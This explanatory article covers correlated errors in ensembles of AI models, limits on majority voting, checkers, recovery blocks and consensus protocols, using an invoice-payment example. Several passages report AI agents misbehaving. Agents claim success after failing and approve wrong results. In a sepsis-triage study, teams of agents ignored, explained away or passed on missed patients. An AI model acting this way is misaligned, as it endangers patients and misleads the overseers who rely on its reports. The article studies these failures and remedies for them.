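| Correlation ρ | 3 voters | 15 voters | Any number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | no limit |
| 0.25 (the invoices) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.464 (Chen's 15 models) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.78 (samples of one model) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of votes describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question, but the accuracy of the vote depends on how often that share exceeds one half. Suppose instead that 77 of the 1,000 invoices are confusing enough that each copy independently gets them wrong 26% of the time, and no copy errs on the rest. One copy still makes 20 wrong payments and two copies err together on 5.2 invoices, so e, ρ and the effective number of votes are the same as before. But a vote among three copies now leaves about 13 wrong payments instead of 5.7, and a vote among 101 copies leaves practically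 none instead of 5.

### Asking one model many times

Sampling one model repeatedly is the cheapest way to collect votes, but it also produces the most similar votes. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, even if it is wrong. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of the vote therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

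Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 agents on five sets of questions. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the probability that at least one agent was right rose from 34% with one agent to 54% with 30. Increasing the team from two agents to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by only 0.3 percentage points there, and by at most 1.3 points on the other four sets. The average correlation between samples was 0.78. The researchers predicted the accuracy of the votes to within half a point on average, using only how often the models gave each answer.

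For answers that are either right or wrong, voting over many samples can provably change accuracy by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), where p̄ is the model's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation in correctness between two samples on the same question. A model that is right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.78 can gain at most about 7 percentage points. The models in the experiment gained on average 11% to 21% of what the limit allowed.

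Making a model choose its words more randomly does not solve the problem. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with one model, the correlation fell and more questions had at least one correct sample, but the vote was no more accurate because the added variety was in the wrong answers.

Eleven of the 13 models had to state an answer before explaining it. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation (0.66 against 0.81) and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from using 30 agents. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a different pattern, in which written reasoning made a model's wrong answers more alike. Its evidence is stronger because it compared each model with itself, while the contrast here rests on two models.

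### Different models, the same wrong answer

A vote among models from different companies is supposed to avoid these shared errors, because the companies train their models separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the smaller leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), when both models in a pair answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On the larger one (349 models, 12,032 questions), they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

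Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points of agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they had different developers and architectures, so the models a company would most want on its panel are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

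A legal benchmark from October 2026 shows the effect on an actual vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3%, or about 19 questions fewer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The right answer received at least one vote on 98.4% of the questions.

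Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. The models also differed widely in accuracy, with the weakest right on only 57.7% of questions, and equal votes let weak models outvote strong ones. Both causes probably contributed. The vote beat the average member, which scored about 75%, and would have ranked fifth among the models. Voting would therefore help a user who doesn't know which model is best, but a user with a few hundred graded questions can find the best model and use it alone.

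### The co-failure ceiling

The 98.4% in the Colombian benchmark is an upper limit for any method that picks one of the 15 answers. Chen calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong the co-failure rate, β, and proves that such a method's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because any answer it picks on those questions is wrong. The limit applies to votes with any weights, to routers, which choose one model for each question, and to cascades, which run a cheap model first and a stronger one if the cheap one appears to have low confidence in its answer. It does not apply to methods that write a new answer from the existing ones. A picking method can beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

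Chen measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five, or 7.9%.

Whether all the models failed on the same question depended more on the question's form than on its subject. When 52 models could choose among given options, at least one answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions correctly. With the options removed, every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions. A model that does not know the answer can still guess the right option, and among dozens of models at least one usually will. The company's question "pay or hold?" has only two options, so a panel will rarely be unanimously wrong on it,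 even when most of its members are wrong.

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. In both versions of the invoice example, every copy has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation, yet three copies are all wrong on 5 invoices in the first version and on 1.4 in the second. Chen proves that for three or more models, even the behaviour of every pair is not enough to determine β.

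In practice, estimates of how often models fail together come out too low when they are based on pairs. A common way to model correlated errors gives each question a difficulty that follows a bell curve and affects all the models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses this method and shows that it implies a floor on the error rate, however many members the group has. If every model is right 80% of the time and the correlation in the underlying difficulty is 0.55, the floor is about 13%. The method closely matched the errors of 12 models on medical questions. But when Chen fitted it to the 67 models, it predicted that all of them would be wrong on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, and the true figure was 2.5 times as high. The prediction was right for pairs and got steadily worse as the pool grew. Chen concludes that all the models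 fail together on a small set of questions, as they do on the five misleading invoices.

Chen's counts are small, and every model may miss a question because the question is flawed. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models missed and judged one ambiguous, one a matter of contested doctrine and one unanswerable without a document the models did not have. A measured β therefore reflects some flaws in the test as well as errors by the models.

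Real methods also fall far short of the ceiling. On the mathematics problems, a perfect router would have scored 94.8%, against 83.6% for the best single model. The routers Chen trained on the pool of 15 models captured almost none of the available gain. When Chen asked a GPT-5 mini model to choose the best model for each question, it chose the same one every time. It is evidently hard to tell from a question's wording which model will get it right.

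### Mixing families

If copies share mistakes because they share training, the obvious remedy is to mix model families, meaning groups of models with a common developer or design. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study from November 2026, tested this with 15 models from five families that judged whether claims were true. They measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

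p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a sizeable gain in diversity.

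The measurements agree with this calculation. Gorbett and colleagues trained small classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

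Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. Up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their text answers were false, and the test could prove that at least 11% were false without an answer key. The test misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. If a company asked its agents opposite questions about its invoices, the test would miss a fraudulent bill that they consistently judged genuine.

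### One vote per family

A panel can also contain near-duplicates that count as separate voters. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, with five models from one family. From the full pattern of correlations among the models, the paper estimated that the 17 were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, the best model was right but an accuracy-weighted vote chose a wrong answer.

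Bugaud therefore let each family vote internally and then gave each family one vote, weighted by its accuracy. On the first benchmark, this recovered 26% of the questions on which the panel had overruled the best model, but lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions. Giving the stronger families extra weight improved total accuracy by 0.49 points on that benchmark and by 0.25 on another, a difference that could be chance. On the third benchmark, which requires reading text in images, this version lost 0.60 points because the largest family was the best at reading text and the method counted its five votes as one.

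A milder correction, which reduced the weight of large families without weighting all families equally, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on each of the three benchmarks. Removing duplicates is worthwhile when they are no better than the other members, but the gains are small.

### Choosing members for their errors

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best panel of k members consists of the k most accurate models. With correlated errors, a slightly weaker member can be more useful if it errs on different questions from the others. They therefore built panels one model at a time, adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the right answer, measured on questions with known answers.

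The test used 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false questions made from a medical exam. Choosing the five most accurate models put four OpenAI models on the panel, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between them. The new method chose models from four developers, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, and its panel erred on 16.3% of the questions instead of 17.0%. Selecting for variety alone did worse, with the error rate levelling off at about 17.3%. After the best model, it added two models that were right on 66% and 67% of the questions. In one of the test runs, the best single model erred on 16.9% of the questions. Even the best selection method therefore made only slightly fewer errors than one call to one model, and it required thousands of questions with known answers.

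### When diversity costs more than it gains

A simple case shows how unequal members make a vote worse. Let a strong model with error rate a vote with two weaker ones, each with error rate b, and suppose that errors are independent and wrong answers always match. The vote is wrong if both weak models err, or if the strong one errs together with at least one weak one. It beats the strong model alone only if

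a / (1 − a) > (b / (1 − b))²

When each partner has an error rate of b = 0.2, the vote helps only if the strong model's error rate is above 5.9%. In the Colombian benchmark, the middle model erred on 27% of the questions, and with two such partners the threshold is about 12%. The best model erred on 9.5%, so a vote with those partners would have been worse than the best model alone even if the models' errors had been independent. Correlated errors would raise the threshold further.

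Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the pool of 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same with groups of five. The panel they selected as the best of 56 reached 83.2%, which was 22 points above the average of its members but below the 86.8% of its strongest member. Giving stronger models more weight limits this loss of accuracy, but requires measuring each model's accuracy first.

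Mixing models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared a group of three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best one. The correlation between members was 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 among the samples. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average and came out ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

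Mixing models also helps with numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, whereas a vote selects one answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for rough estimates of unknown quantities, such as counts and distances, and measured the error in powers of ten. Averaging several samples from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, since each model had its own bias on each question. Averaging the estimates of five small models from different developers gave an error 26% lower than that of the average member, and lower than that of the best member.

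Neither condition would help much with the company's five misleading documents. A second bill for goods already paid for looks genuine to a model from any developer. Similarly, two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a government resolution whose text the models did not have. All 15 models got one of them wrong, and only one model got the other right. Adding a sixteenth model to the vote would not have supplied the text. The company's agents need the record of earlier payments, and something has to compare each invoice with it.

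## Checking an answer instead of counting votes

Any number of agents might agree to pay a second bill for the same goods, but a program that compares each invoice with the record of earlier payments would stop it. Such a program is a checker, which accepts or rejects an answer based on its content. A checker can judge a single answer, so it does not depend on several agents making different mistakes. However, checkers take more work to build because, as Avižienis points out, designers have to write a separate acceptance test for each service, while one voting rule works for every program.

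### Recovery blocks

In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) trace the use of such tests in fault-tolerant software to a 1975 paper by Brian Randell's group in Newcastle, which introduced the recovery block. A recovery block consists of a main version of a program, an acceptance test and one or more spare versions. It works as follows:

1. The computer notes the current state and runs the main version.
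2. The acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program continues and the spares never run.
3. If the result fails the test, or the version crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the earlier state and runs the next spare under the same test.
4. If no spare passes, the whole block fails, and any larger block around it restores its own earlier state and tries a spare of its own.

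Melliar-Smith's 1983 report for NASA, *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, gives the example of sorting a list of numbers. The block holds three sorting programs. The acceptance test requires the output to be in order and to have the same sum as the original list. Checking that the output contains exactly the original numbers would take more computation, so the test compares the sums instead. It would therefore accept "2, 2" as the sorted version of "3, 1".

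Restoring the state erases everything the failed version did, so the spare can start before anyone diagnoses the fault. Restoring can undo changes to a computer's memory but not a payment that has left the bank, so the company's test must run before the agent pays.

Melliar-Smith also calculated how much a recovery block improves reliability. Let f be the probability that a version produces a wrong result, and g the probability that the test misses a wrong result. If all errors are independent and the block has at least one spare, it delivers a wrong result with probability about g × f. With f = 2% and g = 5%, about one result in 1,000 is wrong. Further spares hardly change this figure, because they run only after the test catches an error, and most of the remaining errors are ones it missed. Improving the test therefore prevents more wrong results than adding a third or fourth version.

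Some errors may affect every version and also pass the test, perhaps because the same misunderstanding shaped them all. If such errors occur at rate F, the recovery block's error rate is about g × f + F, and the block does not reduce F. Melliar-Smith expected F to be the larger term in flight-control software, because thorough testing removes most of the independent errors before the program enters service. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make such software reliable enough. But he saw a use for them in maintenance, where an old, thoroughly verified version can serve as the spare while engineers improve the main one.

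Companies may also find it hard to measure g. Melliar-Smith noted that a log of rejected results shows when the test rejects good work, but wrong results that pass don't appear in it.

### The end-to-end argument

Where a check happens in the system matters too. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check every message it carries, but it cannot catch a disk returning wrong data, software garbling the file in memory, or either computer crashing halfway. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its own disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the whole content) and send it back for comparison with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again.

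Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where programmers relied on the network's own checks. The network verified data on every link between gateways, but not while a gateway held it in memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

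Intermediate checks still save time. If a network loses one message in 100 and a file takes 500 messages, the whole file arrives intact in fewer than 1% of attempts, so resending individual messages is much faster than resending the whole file. But the final check is still necessary, however many intermediate checks there are. Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to confirmations. A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender wants to know whether the recipient acted on it, and only the receiving application can confirm that.

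With agents, even that report is weak evidence, because they often claim success when they have failed. An agent's message that it has paid invoice 412 shows only that the agent wrote the message. The company needs two checks. The first takes place just before the payment order goes to the bank, and compares it with the purchase order, the delivery record and earlier payments. The second compares the bank's own statement with what the company owed.

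### One right answer among many

A vote succeeds only if the right answer leads all the others, but a perfect checker needs the right answer to turn up just once. If each independent attempt is right with probability p, at least one of n attempts is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that is right 30% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one right answer in 11 attempts. If its wrong attempts all give the same answer, a majority vote over those attempts has an 8% chance of being right. As the number of attempts grows, the first probability approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

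Real attempts share errors, so a perfect checker gains less than it would if errors were independent. The arithmetic results of Fortuna and Bertalanič imply that it still gains much more than a vote. On a set of harder questions, Chen found that the best of 15 models scored 85%, but at least one model was right on 97%. All 15 failed on the other 3%, and this co-failure rate limits a checker as it limits a vote.

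Chen also proved that if the checker ranks a right answer above a wrong one only half the time, the cascade does no better than choosing between the cheap model and the strong one at random.

### An imperfect checker for the invoices

Suppose the company's checker misses 5% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones, at random. After one attempt at each invoice, the agents have 20 wrong answers and 980 right ones. The checker lets through 20 × 0.05 = 1 wrong payment. It stops the other 19, along with about 10 correct ones, so a clerk has about 29 rejected invoices to examine each month.

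To spare the clerk, the company could have a fresh agent retry each rejected invoice until the checker accepts an answer. This works for the 15 slips, because a second attempt probably avoids them. On the 5 misleading invoices, every attempt gives a wrong answer, and the checker has a 5% chance of accepting it each time. It accepts one after 20 attempts on average, so the company eventually pays all five incorrectly. With the 0.8 slips that get past the checker, the total is 5.8 wrong payments a month, slightly worse than a vote among three copies.

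A limit on retries prevents this. If the company allows one retry and then hands the invoice to the clerk, the checker accepts a misleading invoice with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, so the company makes about 0.5 wrong payments. Each of the other 995 invoices fails the first check with probability 0.015 × 0.95 + 0.985 × 0.01 = 0.0241, and fails both checks with probability 0.0241². The clerk therefore receives about 4.5 misleading invoices and 0.6 others.

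| Procedure | Wrong payments a month | Cases for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 20 | 0 |
| Vote among three copies | 5.7 | 0 |
| One attempt, check, clerk | 1.0 | 29 |
| Two attempts with checks, clerk | 1.3 | 5 |
| Retry until the checker accepts | 5.8 | 0 |

These figures assume that the checker decides independently each time, but an ordinary program gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same answer. If it rejects a misleading invoice once, it always will, and unlimited retries never end. The system then keeps safety but loses liveness. A program can also miss whatever misled the agents. If it compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record but not with earlier payments, it accepts every duplicate bill on the first attempt. The company could measure a miss rate of 5% on ordinary mistakes and never learn about this gap.

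The same checker is also less useful with a weaker agent. If 70% of an agent's answers are wrong, then 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of all attempts are wrong and pass, while 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297 are right and pass, so about 10.5% of accepted answers are wrong. More attempts do not lower that percentage.

### Tests and proofs

For code, the obvious checker is a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can catch only the errors that some test triggers. Melliar-Smith adds that when systems fail, engineers often find that an earlier test had triggered the same fault but nobody recognised the result as wrong.

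A proof checker covers every case at once. It accepts a mathematical argument only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The best-known one, Lean, dates from 2013 and checks proofs that someone has rewritten as program code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean removes the "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. With Lean, mathematicians trust a small core program instead. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, adds in the slides for his talk *Lean* (2026) that users can export a proof and check it independently.

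With a checker like this, the author of a proof can be unreliable. De Moura gives the example of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. An agent can try a proof a thousand times and stop at the first version Lean accepts. Many retries do not let wrong answers through, unlike with the company's checker.

Only some of the mathematics results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 had this protection. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Alex Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

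Even with a proof checker, people must check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant. Melliar-Smith made the same point about software in 1983. Testing, proof and recovery blocks have different weaknesses, so he recommended using all three, but each assumes that the specification is correct. An error in the specification carries over into both the program and the checks. Most work that companies give to agents has no formal specification.

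### Agents that review other agents

No simple program can decide whether an essay is good or an ambiguous invoice has been read correctly, so designers often ask another agent to review the answer. A reviewing agent can handle almost any task, but if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the answer, or on one with similar training, it tends to miss the same errors, which belong to Melliar-Smith's F.

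*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) compares three ways of choosing among several agents' answers: a majority vote, a language model acting as judge, and the paper's own system, AgentAuditor. AgentAuditor splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same, so the solutions form a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, an auditing model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, so it has to judge only the point of disagreement. It picks a branch based on accuracy, logic, the conditions in the question and any unsupported assumptions.

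The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in four existing multi-agent frameworks. AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote across four sets of questions. The plain judge was less accurate than the vote in three frameworks and 0.1 points more accurate in the fourth, so having a model review the answers was not enough to improve on counting them.

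AgentAuditor gained most where the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right, cases in which a majority vote always fails. It chose the right answer in 65% of these cases on GSM8K and in 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Its total accuracy on AMC was still below 25% in every framework, which suggests that on most of those problems no agent had found the right answer.

The majority can also influence the auditor. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may favour the branch with more supporters even when its evidence is weaker. They therefore trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that the number of supporters did not reveal which was right. Merging steps is another weak point, since it relies on the same kind of text comparison as the voter in *The Six Sigma Agent*. With larger models, there may also be fewer right answers for an auditor to recover,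 because more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

Many multi-agent systems already include a checking step that does not work. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a taxonomy that sorts these systems' failures into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and faulty verification. Faulty verification accounts for 23.5% of failures, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). In 9.1% of all failures the agents approved a wrong result, in 8.2% they checked the result incompletely or not at all, and in 6.2% they stopped before the work was done.

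*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also found that verification failures strongly predict failure of the whole task. This is partly true by definition, since a run that approves a wrong final answer has failed. The paper's remedy is to have ordinary code track progress, verify results and decide when to stop, while the model only reasons about causes.

### Teams that check less

Adding agents can reduce checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than a single agent across 12 tasks (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

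In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which alone brought the average cost to $1,080 per patient.

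In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All agents in a team used the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

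The transcripts suggest that teams often did not know their programs were missing patients, and so had not deliberately chosen to catch fewer cases to save money. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and on average some agent noticed the missed patients in only 27% of team runs. An agent that did notice was less likely than a single agent to attempt a fix, and might instead leave the problem to a colleague, explain it away or ignore it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour in an agent, but no agent in these teams was assigned responsibility for the whole program.

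To estimate how much this mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 1,054 runs and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. It had to support each finding with a quotation. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That 84% is correlational, because the researchers could randomly assign the team structure but not the behaviours.

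The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. None of these remedies consistently closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The most reliable remedy combined two measures. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The manager also named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Averaged over the five models, the document alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 15 points over an ordinary team, the safety lead alone by 26, and both together by 32. The lead brought back the testing and fixing seen in single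 agents. The document did not increase testing, and seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious. The safety lead alone was less dependable, as it gave no benefit on Opus 4.1 and closed only part of the gap on Opus 4.7.

The end-to-end argument may explain this. A reviewer approved each module separately, much as the MIT network checked each link separately, while the safety lead was responsible for the assembled program.

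The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. When agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation and still attract readers, teams scored 12 to 17 points below single agents on four models, but only 3 points below on Mythos Preview. Testing, noticing and fixing explained 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Combining the document with the safety lead was again the most reliable remedy, though it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind. On consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's score. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other model families may behave differently.

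The company could also have one agent, or preferably an ordinary program, check the complete list of payments, with the power to hold any of them. That checker would be a single point of failure. If it crashed partway through the list, the other agents would have to detect the crash and agree on a replacement. If two replacements took over at once, both could release the same payment.

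## Reaching agreement when members crash or lie

When a checker crashes, two replacements can both pay the same invoice only if the agents haven't agreed on which of them should take over. Agents can also act on conflicting plans, such as when one pays an invoice while another opens a dispute about it.

Consensus prevents such conflicts. A consensus protocol lets members settle on one value even if some of them fail, and it must meet three conditions. Agreement means no two correct members decide on different values. Validity means the chosen value came from a correct member. Termination means every correct member eventually decides. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

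A group with many decisions to make keeps them in a log, a numbered list of commands, and runs consensus once for each entry. All members start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order, so they end in the same state if each command always has the same effect. Engineers call this state machine replication.

### How many members a group needs

Let n be the number of members and f the number that may fail. A quorum is the number of members whose matching votes are enough for a decision. It can be at most n − f, because the group must be able to decide even when f members are silent. It must also be large enough that any two quorums overlap. Otherwise half of the group could decide to pay an invoice while the other half decides to hold it.

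If members can only crash, any two quorums need to share only one member, because that member will not vote for two conflicting decisions. Two quorums of n − f members share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members, which is at least one when n ≥ 2f + 1. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) gives another argument for 2f + 1. The group must be able to act without hearing from f members, but those f may only be slow, and f of the members that did answer may crash afterwards. At least f + 1 members must therefore know of every decision, and adding the f that may not answer gives 2f + 1.

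If members can lie, the one member that two quorums share may be the liar. Suppose agents A, B and C decide by two matching votes, and C lies. C sends A a vote to pay invoice 412 and sends B a vote to hold it. Counting their own votes, A has two for paying and B has two for holding, so two honest agents act on opposite decisions. To prevent this, any two quorums must share at least f + 1 members, so that at least one is honest. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

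With four members and one liar, a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members, so at least one shared member is honest. With seven members and two liars, a quorum is five, and any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members, so again at least one is honest.

| Members | Quorum, crashes only | Crashes tolerated | Quorum, members may lie | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
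| 3 | 2 | 1 | none works | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These thresholds apply to groups without a trusted judge like the program that counts the votes in *The Six Sigma Agent*.

### Three generals and four

The counting argument shows that one kind of protocol fails with three members, and Lamport and colleagues showed that every protocol does if members can misreport what they heard. In their version of the problem, a commanding general sends an order to two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

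Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first lieutenant that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has to attack, since his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order he heard himself, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

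The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If a protocol let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could run it by each playing m of the parts. One traitor among the three would control only m parts, so the protocol would still work, contradicting the three-general result. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other.

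Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two. Each then obeys the majority of his three reports, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still hold two true reports each. If the commander lies and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants hold the same three reports and reach the same result. This takes nine messages. With more traitors, the generals need further rounds of passing on what they heard, and the number of messages grows quickly. Seven generals with two traitors need 156 messages, and ten with three traitors need 3,609.

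To reach a joint decision, each general uses this protocol to send his opinion to all the others. Every loyal general then has the same list of opinions and applies the same rule to it, such as a majority vote or a median. With agents, ordinary code can distribute the opinions and apply the rule, so each language model only has to produce an opinion.

Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Under these assumptions, unforgeable signatures make it possible to tolerate any number of traitors, because a traitor can no longer misreport what another general wrote. Over an ordinary network, however, a member cannot tell a missing message from a late one.

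### Why agreement may take forever

An agent that has not voted may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a slow model. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that when members cannot tell these cases apart, every protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has at least one possible run in which nobody ever decides. The proof applies to deterministic members that have no clocks and whose messages can take any length of time to arrive. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives exactly once and undamaged, nobody lies, at most one member stops, and only one member has to decide between two values.

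In the proof, a state is open if the group could still reach either decision. If no starting state were open, some would always lead to "pay" and others to "hold". Changing the members' initial opinions one at a time turns one kind of state into the other, so there must be two starting states that differ in only one member's opinion but lead to different decisions. If that member has crashed from the start, the others cannot tell the two states apart and must decide the same way in both. So at least one of the two states must be open.

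The second half shows that the group can stay open. Any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the group in an open state. Otherwise, a single step by one member would settle the outcome, and that member could crash at exactly that point, leaving the others to decide without knowing whether the step had happened. The network can therefore deliver every message in turn while the members keep working forever without reaching a decision.

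Agreement is still possible in practice, as Fischer and colleagues point out, but the theorem shows that a protocol needs a further assumption, either about timing or about what counts as success. One option is to let members make random choices and require a decision only with probability 1. Endless runs are then allowed but have probability 0.

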